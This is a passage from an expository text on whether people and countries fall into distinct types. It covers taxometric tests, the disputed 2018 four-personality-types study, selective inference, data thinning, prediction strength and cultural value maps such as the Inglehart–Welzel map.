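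Suppose there are two types of people who differ by 1.25 standard deviations on every question, and the questions are unrelated within each type. In the lowest and highest slices, nearly everyone belongs to one type, so the covariance of the other two questions is close to zero. In a slice with equal numbers of both types, the covariance is 0.39. The curve therefore has a hump, while a continuum usually gives a flatter curve. A difference of 1.25 standard deviations is the usual minimum for a suitable question, according to *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*.

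Researchers used to judge these curves by eye. Since 2007 most have simulated two sets of comparison data that match the real data, one from a continuum and one from two classes, and measured how far the real curve lies from the curve for each. The comparison curve fit index, or CCFI, is the real curve's distance from the continuum curve divided by the sum of both distances. If the real curve is three times as far from the continuum curve as from the two-class curve, the index is 0.75. Values above 0.55 favour two classes, values below 0.45 favour a continuum, and values in between are ambiguous. In one set of simulations, the average index across several taxometric methods was right 99.4 percent of the time.

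In *Dimensions over categories* (2020), Haslam, McGrath and colleagues combined 317 findings of this kind from 183 articles on personality, mental disorders and other psychological differences. A continuum fitted better in 240 findings, two classes fitted better in 53, and 24 were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. None of the 17 subject areas clearly favoured classes.

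The choice of comparison greatly affected the conclusions. Studies that did not use the index produced another 185 findings, and 58 percent of these were of classes, compared with 17 percent of the findings from studies that used it. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the older categories are spurious.

They still list six psychological conditions as plausible categories, including problem gambling, alcohol use disorder and autism, though most have only one independent replication. The case for autism has since weakened because of the merged samples that Toffalini and colleagues criticised. However, Haslam and colleagues had found no clear effect of such merging across the whole literature.

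The candidate closest to values is religious fundamentalism, which tested as categorical in two samples of young people from Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Both samples come from the same article, and no other research group had replicated the result by 2020.

One objection is that these studies may have missed rare types because almost everyone in an ordinary sample belongs to the majority. Haslam and colleagues reply that larger samples did not give higher index values, and that the average index for mental disorders was about the same in clinical samples (0.401) and community samples (0.410), although disorders are much more common among patients. This is good evidence about psychiatric categories, but it is less informative about claims that people fall into four or five value types. The method compares one continuum with only two classes, so an analyst would have to test each type against everyone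 else.

### Four personality types in 1.5 million people

In 2018 Martin Gerlach and three colleagues reported at least four personality types in data from more than 1.5 million people. They used four sets of answers to online questionnaires about the "Big Five" traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. For the set with the longest questionnaire, Amaral Lab's published code, *Personality Types*, starts with 145,388 people's answers to 300 questions. The researchers used factor analysis to turn each person's answers into five scores. They then fitted Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of groups and used BIC to choose among them.

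That procedure gave 13 groups. The researchers suspected that most were spurious, so they compared the density of people around each group's centre with the density at the same point in randomised data. Only four centres were significantly denser than expected. Ones and Wiernik summarise these four types in *On "New" Personality Types*. The "average" type is within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait, and the "role model" is low on neuroticism and high on the other four. The "reserved" type is low on openness and neuroticism. The "self-centered" type is high on extraversion and low on agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness.

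The analysis discarded nine of 13 groups, which is more than most cluster analyses attempt, but its randomised data came from a weak null model. That model drew the five traits independently, which is column shuffling applied to trait scores. Ones and Wiernik object that the Big Five are correlated, so some combinations will be more common than others. The role model type, for example, lies on the favourable side of the average on every trait. If all five traits correlated with each other at 0.2, with neuroticism reversed, a single Gaussian cloud would place 7.7 percent of people in that region, compared with 3.1 percent if the traits were independent.

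Factor analysis can produce almost uncorrelated scores, which would remove most of this effect, but skewed scores may still depend on each other in other ways. *Commentary: A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues, 2020) simulated two scores from a single skewed distribution with one peak and ran the 2018 procedure on them. The best mixture had seven groups, and three passed the density test as "meaningful". This error occurred only when the scores were both skewed and dependent on each other. The real trait scores were skewed and appeared somewhat dependent, but Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much this affected the four types.

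In *Reply to Katahira et al.* (2019), a response to an earlier version of the commentary, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral accepted that skew can produce false types this way but argued that it couldn't explain their own result. Dividing people by whether they were above or below average on each trait gives 32 combinations. The three types other than "average" each fell in one of the five most overpopulated combinations, and simulated data with the same skew had far fewer people there.

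But each trait was again drawn independently in that simulation, so the comparison shows only that skew alone is not enough to produce the types. Katahira and colleagues had argued that skew and dependence together could produce them. A stricter test would be to simulate answers to the 300 questions from a continuous factor model, with the skew and steps of the real data, and then repeat the factor analysis, the mixture models and the density test. Neither side reported such a test in this exchange.

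A separate critique by Freudenstein and colleagues found that only 42 percent of respondents in the 300-question data belonged to exactly one of the four types. Katahira and colleagues noted that 45.5 percent of their simulated people fell into one of the three false types, so a skewed continuum could explain the low figure. Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019), in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*, accepted the 42 percent figure but said they had never meant to assign everyone to a type. They proposed a tighter boundary around each centre, at most 0.8 trait-score units away. At 0.8, only 5 percent of respondents belong to any type, and 98 percent of those belong to just one. At some distances from its centre, the reserved type had up to 75 percent more people than the randomised data had at the same distances.

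The critics also questioned how well the types replicated. Freudenstein and colleagues found more than four meaningful clusters in some of the other data sets. Gerlach and colleagues attributed the extra clusters to shorter questionnaires, and said extra clusters also appeared when they removed questions from the longest questionnaire. They describe the four types as the ones they could reproduce in all four data sets, while Ones and Wiernik count two of them in only three. Other studies with more than 1,000 participants have favoured three, four or five types, according to *Personality types revisited*, and two of the four types from 2018 had profiles that earlier research had not found.

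Gerlach told Live Science that the types were like lumps in pancake batter, with people everywhere but slightly more of them in some places. He did not claim that there were gaps between the types. The evidence supports the existence of regions that are denser than they would be if the traits were independent. Nobody in these exchanges has tested whether those regions would also be denser than expected under a continuum with skewed, dependent traits. A few dense regions in a continuum are also a much weaker finding than four kinds of people.

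### How often the tests miss real groups

A test may find no clusters because it has low power, meaning a low chance of detecting groups that exist. In *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022) simulated groups with known separations and counted how often k-means gave an average silhouette of at least 0.5. The table shows the percentage of simulations that met this cutoff for two equal groups measured on two variables.

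| Total number of people | Centres 3 standard deviations apart | Centres 4 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 82 |
| 20 | 55 | 92 |
| 40 | 38 | 97 |
| 80 | 22 | 98 |
| 160 | 22 | 100 |

Separation mattered much more than sample size. When the centres were three standard deviations apart, larger samples made detection less likely, probably because the true silhouette is just below 0.5 and only small samples exceed 0.5 by chance. If one group contained only a tenth of the people, the centres had to be about five standard deviations apart for the groups to be detected. In another simulation with 1,000 people and 15 variables, two groups never reached the cutoff without dimensionality reduction, even when their centres were about eight standard deviations apart.

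The cutoff gave no false positives in 100 simulations of a single group, but the two variables in those simulations were uncorrelated. If the variables were strongly correlated, the data would be close to a single bell curve, which we saw passes this cutoff when k-means splits it in half.

Tests that compare the data with simulations gain power from larger samples, but the separation between clusters matters more. SigClust would need roughly 500 people to detect two clusters nine times out of ten if they were equal bell curves two standard deviations apart on a single question. It would need about 40,000 people if the curves were one standard deviation apart, and tens of millions if they were 0.4 apart, the difference that Toffalini and colleagues consider plausible for a single psychological measure. Reaching a separation of four standard deviations would take 100 uncorrelated questions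 with a difference of 0.4 each.

A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that people lie on a continuum. To interpret such a result, analysts can simulate a second set of tables that contain groups of the size and separation they expected to find. If the test detects those groups in 95 percent of the tables, its failure to find them in the real data is good evidence against groups of that kind. If it detects them in only 20 percent, the study could not have shown whether such groups exist.

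## Checking the groups on data that did not create them

Researchers who find clusters often test whether the clusters differ. They might compare a "traditional" and a "liberal" cluster on each value question and report p-values below 0.001. If the researchers used the same questions to form the clusters, these p-values are no evidence that the clusters are real, because the algorithm grouped respondents so that the groups' answers would differ.

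### Why clusters always differ

Suppose people's scores follow a single bell curve and we cut it at the mean. The upper half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.8 below. The usual t-statistic for the difference between the halves is about 1.32 times the square root of the sample size, according to a formula in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024). About 2 is enough for significance at the 5 percent level, but the statistic is 13 for 100 people and 42 for 1,000, so collecting more data makes the false result look stronger.

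The two averages still describe the halves accurately. The p-value is wrong because it assumes that someone fixed the groups before seeing the scores.

Confidence intervals fail in the same way. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated data, clustered them and calculated ordinary 90 percent intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true difference 91 percent of the time when the clusters were well separated, but only 37 percent of the time when the data had no real clusters, which is when a researcher most needs a warning.

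### Selective inference

An ordinary p-value compares the observed difference between two clusters with the differences in all the data sets that chance could produce. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, correct the test by counting only the data sets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. To find these, they move the two clusters together and apart along the line between their centres, leave the rest of the data unchanged, and work out at which distances the algorithm still returns them.

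For example, suppose two clusters of ten people each, based on two questions, have centres 2 units apart, and each answer contains normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If someone had fixed the groups in advance, chance would produce a distance of at least d with probability e^(−2.5d²), so the p-value would be 0.00005. But if the algorithm returns these clusters only when their centres are at least 1.8 apart, the comparison includes only data sets that meet that minimum. The p-value is the share of those with a distance of at least 2, which is e^(−10)/e^(−8.1), or 0.15. If the minimum were 1 instead of 1.8, the p-value would be 0.0006.

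In simulations without clusters, the corrected p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 5 percent threshold gives 5 percent false positives. Gao and colleagues also divided 600 immune cells of a single type into three clusters by gene activity. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the corrected values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three cell types, the corrected values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

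The correction can also miss real differences. When Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length, five of the pairs of clusters they tested contained different species. Only two of these pairs had corrected p-values below 0.05, although the clusters in the other three looked clearly different in a plot. The centres in those three pairs were barely further apart than the smallest distance at which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters.

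The basic method assumes normal noise that is independent between cases and questions and has a known, equal variance. An extension allows the noise to be correlated between questions if the analyst knows the correlations. Overestimating the variance keeps the test valid in large samples but reduces its power. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the approach to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapted it to test one question at a time. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) covers clusters that k-means finds in the internal representations of some neural networks.

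All these methods need an exact account of how the analyst arrived at the clusters. If the analyst tried several values of k and kept the most interesting groups, the correction does not cover that choice. Neufeld and colleagues also found that one of the k-means tests was surprisingly sensitive to the random start.

A significant result means only that the clusters' true averages differ. It can show that noise did not create the groups, but it can't rule out a continuum, because slices of a continuum also have different true averages. If we measure men's heights with an error of a quarter of an inch and treat only that error as noise, a valid test should find that the three height slices differ, because they do. The test treats a single bell curve as "no difference" only if the analyst counts all variation between people as noise. Country averages from large surveys have small sampling errors,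 so almost any division of countries by their values would pass the test.

### Splitting the cases and splitting the answers

A more familiar safeguard is to cluster half the respondents and test for differences in the other half. This fails because the people in the second half don't belong to any cluster, so the analyst has to use their answers to assign them to clusters, then test for differences in those same answers. If the answers follow a single bell curve and we split the second half at the first half's mean, the means of the two groups still differ by 1.6 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues simulated this procedure on data without clusters, and the p-values were far too small.

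Data thinning splits every answer rather than the respondents. Suppose a person's score is 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The software halves the score to 3 and draws a random number with a standard deviation of 1, say 0.7. It puts 3.7 in one table and the remaining 2.3 in another. The noise in the original score makes the two parts rise and fall together, but the random number moves them in opposite directions. With normal noise of known variance, the two effects cancel and the parts are independent. The analyst clusters the first table, keeps each person's cluster label in the second, and tests whether the clusters differ there.

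The cancellation depends on using the right variance. If 1,000 people come from one bell curve and the variance the analyst uses is 10 percent too low, the false positive rate is about 26 percent instead of 5, according to a formula from Hivert and colleagues. If the data do contain clusters, the right variance is the one inside each cluster, which the analyst can't calculate without knowing the clusters. Hivert and colleagues conclude that thinning is impractical for this purpose.

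They also tried a version of thinning designed for counts on 454 cells of one type and got a false positive rate of 100 percent. The rate fell to 5 percent when they clustered and tested each gene separately, so correlations between genes had caused the errors. Neufeld and colleagues got better results with a different set of cells, although the p-values were still somewhat too small. Value questions are correlated too, so thinning them one at a time would be risky.

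As Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) note in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, their method can't thin a single yes-or-no or multiple-choice survey answer, but it can thin a country's total. If 400 of 1,000 respondents say yes, thinning the total in half is the same as dividing the respondents at random into two groups of 500 and counting the yes answers in each. Splitting respondents works when the cases are countries, because every country appears in both halves and keeps its label. Keeping each respondent's answers together also avoids the problem with correlated questions. But as with selective inference, a significant difference in the second half would show only that sampling error did not create the groups.

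For groups of individual respondents, a more practical check is probably to simulate answers from a continuum, as in the last section, and run the same clustering and tests on them. If the simulated clusters also differ by 1.6 standard deviations, a continuum could have produced the difference in the real data. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) caution in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that this works only if the simulated data reproduce whatever creates false separation in the real data.

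### Prediction strength

Splitting the respondents in half can also show whether both halves produce the same groups. Tibshirani and Walther turned this check into a rule for choosing the number of groups, k.

1. Divide the cases at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Cluster each half separately into k groups.
3. Assign each test case to the nearest centre from the training half.
4. For each test cluster, calculate the share of its pairs that the training centres also put together.
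5. Take the lowest share as the score, and average the scores over several random divisions.
6. Choose the largest k with an average score of at least 0.8 or 0.9.

Suppose the test half contains two clusters of five people. Grouping them by the training centres keeps the first cluster together but moves one person out of the second. Six of the second cluster's ten pairs are still together, so the score is 0.6 and the two-group solution fails. With one group the score is always 1, so the rule allows the conclusion that there are no separate clusters.

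In the simulations described earlier for the gap statistic, prediction strength with k-means correctly chose one group in all 50 data sets without clusters. It also found three groups in 1,000 dimensions every time, where the gap statistic had mostly failed. But it found all four overlapping groups only once, and the two long, distant groups in 27 of 50 data sets.

Tibshirani and Walther also tested gene data from 85 breast cancer patients, in which earlier researchers had found at least four classes. Two, three and four groups scored 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34, so none came close to passing. They also tried k-means, because trees built from half the data can look quite different from the original tree. The main division of the tree still scored only 0.59, although one pair of the four classes scored 0.92 when tested alone.

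A high score doesn't rule out a continuum. Tibshirani and Walther proved that, for equal, round, widely separated clusters in two or more dimensions, the score falls to at most about two-thirds in large samples when k exceeds the number of clusters. The proof works because an extra cut through a round cluster is equally likely to run in any direction. That isn't true of the elongated clouds discussed under bootstrap stability. Even if the data came from a single bell curve, splitting 2,000 people into halves would give a score of about 0.91 for two groups, which is enough to pass.

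*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) describes a variant with the same weakness. It clusters 70 percent of the cases and trains a classifier to predict those clusters. It then clusters the remaining cases and uses the adjusted Rand index to compare the results with the classifier's predictions.

### New waves, new questions and new teams

Two halves of one survey share its sampling, translations and year, so checking the groups on a separate survey can expose errors caused by any of these. *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2022) shows how to apply the usual checks, including stability, plots and comparisons with outside information, to a second data set.

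Assigning each new case to the nearest old centre puts every case in one of the old types, even if the new data contain no clusters. Researchers should therefore also cluster the new data from scratch, using the same questions, scaling, distance, algorithm and rule for choosing k, all fixed beforehand. If the cases are countries, researchers can then compare the old and new groups directly using the adjusted Rand index. If the cases are individuals, the two surveys contain different people, so each new respondent needs two labels, one from the old centres and one from the new clustering.

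A new wave of the same survey is usually the easiest test to pass. The respondents are new, but most of the countries and questions are the same, and a country's average answers are unlikely to change much in a few years. A new set of questions is a harder test because it can show that the groups depended on one questionnaire. Data from another team can also show whether the groups depended on the first team's sampling, translation or coding. Bi and colleagues warn that even an independent sample doesn't fully correct for choosing a claim from many possible comparisons after seeing the results.

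Slices of a continuum can look like types even on new questions, if those questions correlate with the score we cut. If we cut a score at its mean and a new question correlates with it at 0.5, the two halves will differ on that question by 0.8 standard deviations. With 1,000 people, the t-statistic would be about 14. This test is valid because the new question did not form the groups, but a continuum would produce the same result.

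A gap between clusters is more informative, because one that arose by chance should disappear in new data. If the first survey shows few people near the border between two clusters, researchers can keep the line between the original centres fixed and check whether new respondents are also scarce at the same place.

### Outside variables

A country's wealth, location or main religion can serve as a check on the clusters if it was not used to form them. An ordinary test for a difference in wealth between clusters is then not circular, although it still treats neighbouring countries as independent. If the clusters clearly match one of these variables, they are unlikely to be only noise.

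But groups made by slicing a continuum can also differ in wealth. If a value score correlates at 0.7 with national income, cutting the score at the mean will produce two groups whose incomes differ by 1.1 standard deviations. They can also look like real clusters on a map. If values change steadily from north to south, cutting the scale into three will produce three bands of neighbouring countries.

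An analyst can test whether group membership adds information beyond the underlying scores by predicting income from the scores alone, then adding group membership and checking whether predictions improve for countries not used to fit the model. The scores-only model should allow for curved relations, which can otherwise look like jumps between groups. An abrupt change in values at a national or religious border would also be evidence for distinct types if wealth and other likely causes changed only gradually there.

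### A checklist for published groupings

Readers can ask the following questions about any published grouping. If a question has no answer, the claim is untested on that point but not necessarily false.

1. **Cases and sampling:** Who or what did the researchers group, and how did they select them? Did they merge separately recruited samples or include near-copies?
2. **Distance and algorithm:** How did they scale the answers and measure distance, and which algorithm or linkage did they use? Do other reasonable choices put the same cases together?
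3. **Choice of k:** Which rule did they use, what range did they try, and did they look at the groups before deciding?
4. **One group:** Could their rule have returned k = 1?
5. **Stability:** What did they resample, and how stable was each cluster?
6. **Null model:** Did they repeat the whole analysis on simulated continuous data with the same correlations, skew and answer options?
7. **New data:** Did anyone cluster new data from scratch, with the choices fixed beforehand, and compare the groups' members or profiles as well as their number?

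## Cultural zones drawn from value surveys

The best-known groupings by values are of countries. On the most widely reprinted map, Protestant Europe, Latin America and the Confucian countries each have a zone, and later studies, including the Moral Machine experiment, have compared their groups with it. Other researchers have drawn rival maps from surveys of teachers, students and managers. The maps agree on several zones, but people rather than algorithms drew the borders on most of them.

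### How the Inglehart–Welzel map is made

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the map from the World Values Survey and the related European Values Study. It starts from ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, a preference for free expression over order and economic stability, and whether children should learn independence or obedience. Each country, whatever its population, is represented by ten averages, one per indicator.

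Factor analysis then reduces the ten numbers to two. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security above all) to self-expression values (trust, tolerance, personal freedom). Together the two axes account for about 70 percent of the differences between country averages.

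In *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2023) rebuilt the map for 54 countries from the survey's sixth wave. Their two components explained 71 percent of the variance. The second depended mainly on happiness and on the preference for free expression over security, so it was not the traditional–secular axis. Religion, abortion and national pride all loaded on the first. They suggest that the original map may differ because it weights respondents or draws on earlier waves.

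### Who draws the borders

Inglehart and Wayne Baker used the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of civilisations as a guide when they drew an early version of the zones in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000). The zones did not come from a clustering algorithm, and their labels mix religion (Catholic Europe), language (English-speaking) and geography (Latin America).

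The scores often don't match the cultural zones. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) lists the positions of 64 societies surveyed in 1999–2001, counting East and West Germany separately. The distances below are calculated from those positions, on a map about four units wide and four high.

| Society | Its zone | Nearest society on the map | Nearest member of its own zone |
|---|---|---|---|
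| Britain | English-speaking | Austria, 0.12 | Canada, 0.60 |
| Argentina | Latin America | Portugal, 0.09 | Chile, 0.23 |
| Chile | Latin America | Vietnam, 0.20 | Argentina, 0.23 |
| Venezuela | Latin America | Nigeria, 0.15 | Mexico, 0.17 |
| Iceland | Protestant Europe | Austria, 0.28 | Netherlands, 0.55 |
| Japan | Confucian | East Germany, 0.48 | South Korea, 1.35 |

Other societies are closest to a member of their own cultural zone. Canada and the United States are each other's nearest neighbours, as are China and South Korea. But an algorithm given only these two scores would probably not group Britain with Ireland, which is 1.18 units away, while leaving out Austria.

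A comparison of variances leads to the same conclusion. Zone membership accounts for 59 percent of the variance between societies on the traditional–secular axis and 52 percent on the other. If the countries formed a single round, bell-shaped cloud with no groups in it, k-means with only seven groups would account for about 78 percent. The nine zones that Inglehart and Welzel used are therefore far from the tightest possible groups, but they can still help test whether history matters. Their borders follow history and capture more than half the variation, which is evidence that history and values are linked, provided nobody adjusted the borders to fit the scores.

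Some adjustment has probably occurred, since the zones have changed between editions. The 2005 list had separate Islamic and sub-Saharan African zones. By 2017 these had merged into an African-Islamic zone, and the Baltic states had gained their own zone. *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* has eight zones, with no Baltic zone and with "West & South Asia" in place of South Asia.

Countries also move on the map between editions. Lithuania bordered China and Poland lay next to Brazil on the 2017 map, but both pairs were well apart in 2020, according to the online magazine Big Think. The survey organisation nevertheless describes "astoundingly stable moral positions of countries and their larger culture zones" in its announcement of the current edition, *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). Both can be true if the broad layout persists while individual countries drift, but a country near a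 border may then change neighbours between editions.

De Benedictis and colleagues measured how compact the zones are. Two countries in the same zone were 1.82 units apart on average, and two in different zones were 3.63 apart. This gap doesn't show that the zones are separate clusters, because a continuum can produce a similar one. If we cut a single round cloud of points into quarters through its centre, points from different quarters are also nearly twice as far apart on average as points from the same quarter.

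The newest data are not yet enough to show whether the zones replicate. According to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page, fieldwork for the eighth wave began in January 2024 and was scheduled to last until 2026, and the European Values Study (2023) agreed to run a joint survey in Europe in 2026. The latest edition of the map still uses data from earlier waves.

A new method may make the comparison easier when the data arrive. In work that the University of the Philippines summarised in January 2026, John Lawrence Euste, Hannah Christina Arjonillo and Caesar Saloma map each of the first seven waves separately. For each wave, they also plot individual respondents around their country's average. They confirm that richer societies score higher on both axes. One could test the zones by fixing their borders from the old waves and checking whether countries' new averages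 fall within them.

### What the zones add to wealth

Rich countries are over-represented in some zones and absent from others, so the zones might reflect little more than differences in income. Inglehart and Welzel checked this by predicting the 64 societies' scores from wealth, employment structure and years of communist rule, then adding a constant for each zone.

| Predictors | Traditional–secular, % explained | Survival–self-expression, % explained |
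|---|---|---|
| National income per head | 14 | 60 |
| Income and industrial or service employment | 45 | 61 |
| The same, plus years of communist rule | 63 | 74 |
| The same, plus cultural zone | 80 | 84 |
| Cultural zone alone | 59 | 52 |

The zones add 17 percentage points on one axis and 10 on the other. They carry information, mostly about religion and authority, that wealth and communism don't capture.

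The sizes of the constants show which zones contribute. Confucian societies have the largest deviation, at 1.25 units more secular than their economies and political histories predict. Catholic Europe barely deviates (−0.19 and 0.05 on the two axes), so most of what sets it apart on the map is its income and, in some countries, its communist past. Latin America and South Asia deviate in almost the same way. Their constants are 0.26 units apart, less than the model's average error of 0.36 on a single axis.

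Inglehart and Welzel derived the constants from surveys in 1981–1995 and tested the model on the 1999–2001 wave. This is a stronger test than most cultural maps have had, especially for the 12 societies the survey had never covered before. The model's average error for those 12 was 0.34, compared with 0.99 from predicting the world average for each. But the formula also included wealth, employment and communist rule, so its accuracy cannot be attributed to the zones alone.

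### An algorithm finds three zones

Zoran Pavlović and Bojan Todosijević (2020) used an algorithm to draw the borders, which the makers of the map had not done. They ran k-means on the two scores for 101 countries and chose the number of groups with the variance ratio criterion, also called the Calinski–Harabasz index. They found three zones instead of eight or nine. "Secularized authority" combines secular values with low self-expression, "traditional authority" is low on both axes, and "emancipation" is high on both.

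The criterion is undefined for one group, so this analysis could not have concluded that countries form a continuum. It could also easily have favoured three groups even if the countries formed a single cloud. For 101 points in one round, bell-shaped cloud, the criterion is about 46 for two groups and 57 for three or four, and it declines slowly after that.

Pavlović and Todosijević found that zone membership closely follows communist history and economic development, and that the three zones differ in how democratic their countries are. Those variables were not used to form the groups, so the zones are not just noise, but slices of a continuum would also pass this test. Their result also shows that the two scores alone do not produce eight zones.

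### One dimension or two

The layout of the map depends on a step called rotation. Factor analysis first finds the direction in which countries differ most. The analyst may then rotate the axes so that each question relates mainly to one axis, which makes the axes easier to name.

Agner Fog compared many cross-cultural studies in 2020 and argues that rotation has hidden how similar their results are. Without rotation, the strongest dimension runs diagonally across the Inglehart–Welzel map, from the traditional, survival-minded corner at the lower left to the secular, self-expressive corner at the upper right. It tracks economic, technological and institutional development. The second, much weaker dimension runs vertically and mostly reflects what is distinctive about East Asia.

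Inglehart and Welzel, who made the map, have moved some way in this direction. In 2013 Welzel suggested that both dimensions belong to a single process of "human empowerment". He and Sjoerd Beugelsdijk later found that the data only weakly justify two dimensions and that one might be enough. Inglehart concluded in 2018 that one combined factor is enough to describe modernisation.

Standardising the scores affects clustering because it gives both axes the same spread. Suppose the first dimension accounts for 50 percent of the variance and the second for 20. On the original scale, countries would be spread about 1.6 times as widely along the first. Standardising therefore gives differences on the second dimension more weight than they had in the answers. If we kept only the first dimension, the zones would become segments of a line from less to more modernised. The Confucian group would probably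 lose the most separation, since its distinct position comes largely from the second dimension.

### Maps from teachers, managers and earlier studies

Shalom Schwartz drew a map of countries from a separate survey, which asks people to rate how important about 57 values are as guiding principles in their lives. He wanted similar respondents everywhere, so he used schoolteachers and university students instead of national samples. For each country he calculated seven scores, including embeddedness (the group and its traditions come first), egalitarianism, hierarchy and harmony. He measured the distance between two countries as the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. He then placed the countries on a plane, preserving those distances as well as possible.

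The 2006 version covers 76 national cultures and has seven regions: Western Europe, the English-speaking countries, Latin America, Eastern Europe, South Asia, the Confucian countries, and Africa with the Middle East. Schwartz drew lines around them on the plot, as he had partitioned his circle of individual values. Some countries fell outside their expected region, such as Bolivia and Peru, which lie apart from the rest of Latin America. He attributes this to weaker European influence. He validated the scores on the seven dimensions with a second questionnaire, but this did not test the regions.

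GLOBE, an international research programme on leadership, surveyed about 17,000 middle managers in some 60 societies. Its ten clusters are Anglo, Nordic Europe, Germanic Europe, Latin Europe, Eastern Europe, Latin America, Confucian Asia, Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. Vipin Gupta, Paul Hanges and Peter Dorfman (2002) first assigned 61 societies to these clusters based on earlier research, language, religion and geography. They then used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best separate predefined groups, and reported strong support for all ten clusters.

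That procedure can show that the assigned clusters differ in their average values, but not that ten is the right number or that the clusters are separate, because it doesn't compare them with other groupings. It can also overfit. GLOBE measures nine cultural dimensions twice, once for how things are and once for how they should be, and with 18 scores for 61 societies, the method would separate even randomly assigned groups far better than chance. Only its accuracy on data not used to fit the weighted sums counts as support.

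Ronen and Shenkar (2013), in *Mapping world cultures*, combined earlier groupings instead of collecting new answers. They accepted studies of work-related values that covered at least 15 countries and grouped those countries empirically. They excluded student samples and clusters fixed in advance, and merged results from studies that relied on the same data. Their updated map replaces the intuitive borders of their 1985 version with empirical ones and shows three nested levels of similarity, with 11 clusters at the broadest level.

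A cluster's cohesion is measured by how often earlier studies separated its members, averaged over every pair. A score of 0 means that no study ever separated them. Suppose three countries appear in the same five studies. Two of them are always together, but the third is apart from both in two of the studies. The proportions for the three pairs are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, so the average is 0.27. The Arab and Anglo clusters were the most cohesive on this measure, and the Confucian and Far Eastern ones were the least. Latin American countries did not form a single cohesive cluster, despite sharing a religion and the Spanish language.

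This is consensus clustering with studies in place of resamples, so a cluster can be cohesive without a gap around it. The low score for the Confucian cluster is more informative, because it shows that the grouping depended on the study.

### How much people differ within a country

All these maps show averages, which leave out most of the variation in values. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that used psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as individualism and deference to power. They found that about 80 percent of the variation in values was between people in the same country and only about 20 percent was between countries. Profession, wealth and political freedom were often better ways to group people than nationality.

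If 80 percent of the variance lies within countries and the distributions are bell-shaped, the averages of two randomly chosen countries would typically differ by 0.56 of the standard deviation within a country. If we picked one person from each, the person from the country with the higher average would have the higher score only about 65 percent of the time.

Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) reached a similar conclusion, even though Schwartz also drew one of the maps. They analyzed three surveys, which covered 41,968 teachers and students in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most, and only conformity fit the pattern expected if cultures are systems of shared meaning.

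Zones explain even less of the differences between people than countries do. If the 80–20 split applied to the Inglehart–Welzel axes, zones that explain a little over half of the differences between countries would explain about 11 percent of the differences between people. The split is probably less extreme for some of the map's questions, such as the acceptability of homosexuality, where country averages run from 1.1 in Armenia to 8.5 in Sweden on a ten-point scale.

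There are good arguments for using national averages. Inglehart and Welzel argued in 2003 that a pattern between countries can be real even when individuals show no similar pattern. They were responding to the charge that they had inferred individual attitudes from national figures. Michael Minkov and Hofstede (2012) also grouped regions within 28 countries by their average values and found that regions overwhelmingly clustered with others from the same country. An average over thousands of respondents is precise even when individuals vary enormously, so a zone can be a sound grouping of countries but a poor way to predict any one person's values. Testing whether people themselves fall into types requires an analysis of individuals.

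Averages also don't show how attitudes combine. De Benedictis and colleagues give the example of two countries where half the people believe in God and half trust others. The averages are identical, even though the believers are the people who trust others in one country and the people who don't in the other. When the researchers measured these patterns of association in the survey, the distances between countries were almost uncorrelated with distances on the Inglehart–Welzel map (r = −0.03). The zones therefore group countries by their average answers and give almost no information about which answers go together.

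### Whether the questions mean the same everywhere

The distance between two countries is meaningful only if their people in effect answered the same question. Translation, religion and habits of answering can all lead people to understand or answer a question differently. De Benedictis and colleagues compare the distributions of the ten indicators and trace the difference between Pakistan and Thailand to one of them, the importance of God, which may not mean the same to a Thai Buddhist as to a Pakistani Muslim. China had the highest share of missing answers to that question, at 16 percent.

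The usual statistical check is for measurement invariance, which means that the questions in an index relate to each other in the same way in every country, and that people with the same underlying attitude would give the same answers wherever they live. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested Inglehart's and Welzel's value indices for it and concluded that the indices were not comparable outside the rich post-industrial democracies.

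Welzel and Inglehart replied in the same year that the test rests on a mistaken idea of an index. They argued that the parts of an index need not correlate within each country, just as the parts of a democracy score need not. They judge an index by whether its national averages relate to outside facts, such as the strength of democratic institutions, as theory predicts, and the averages of their own index do.

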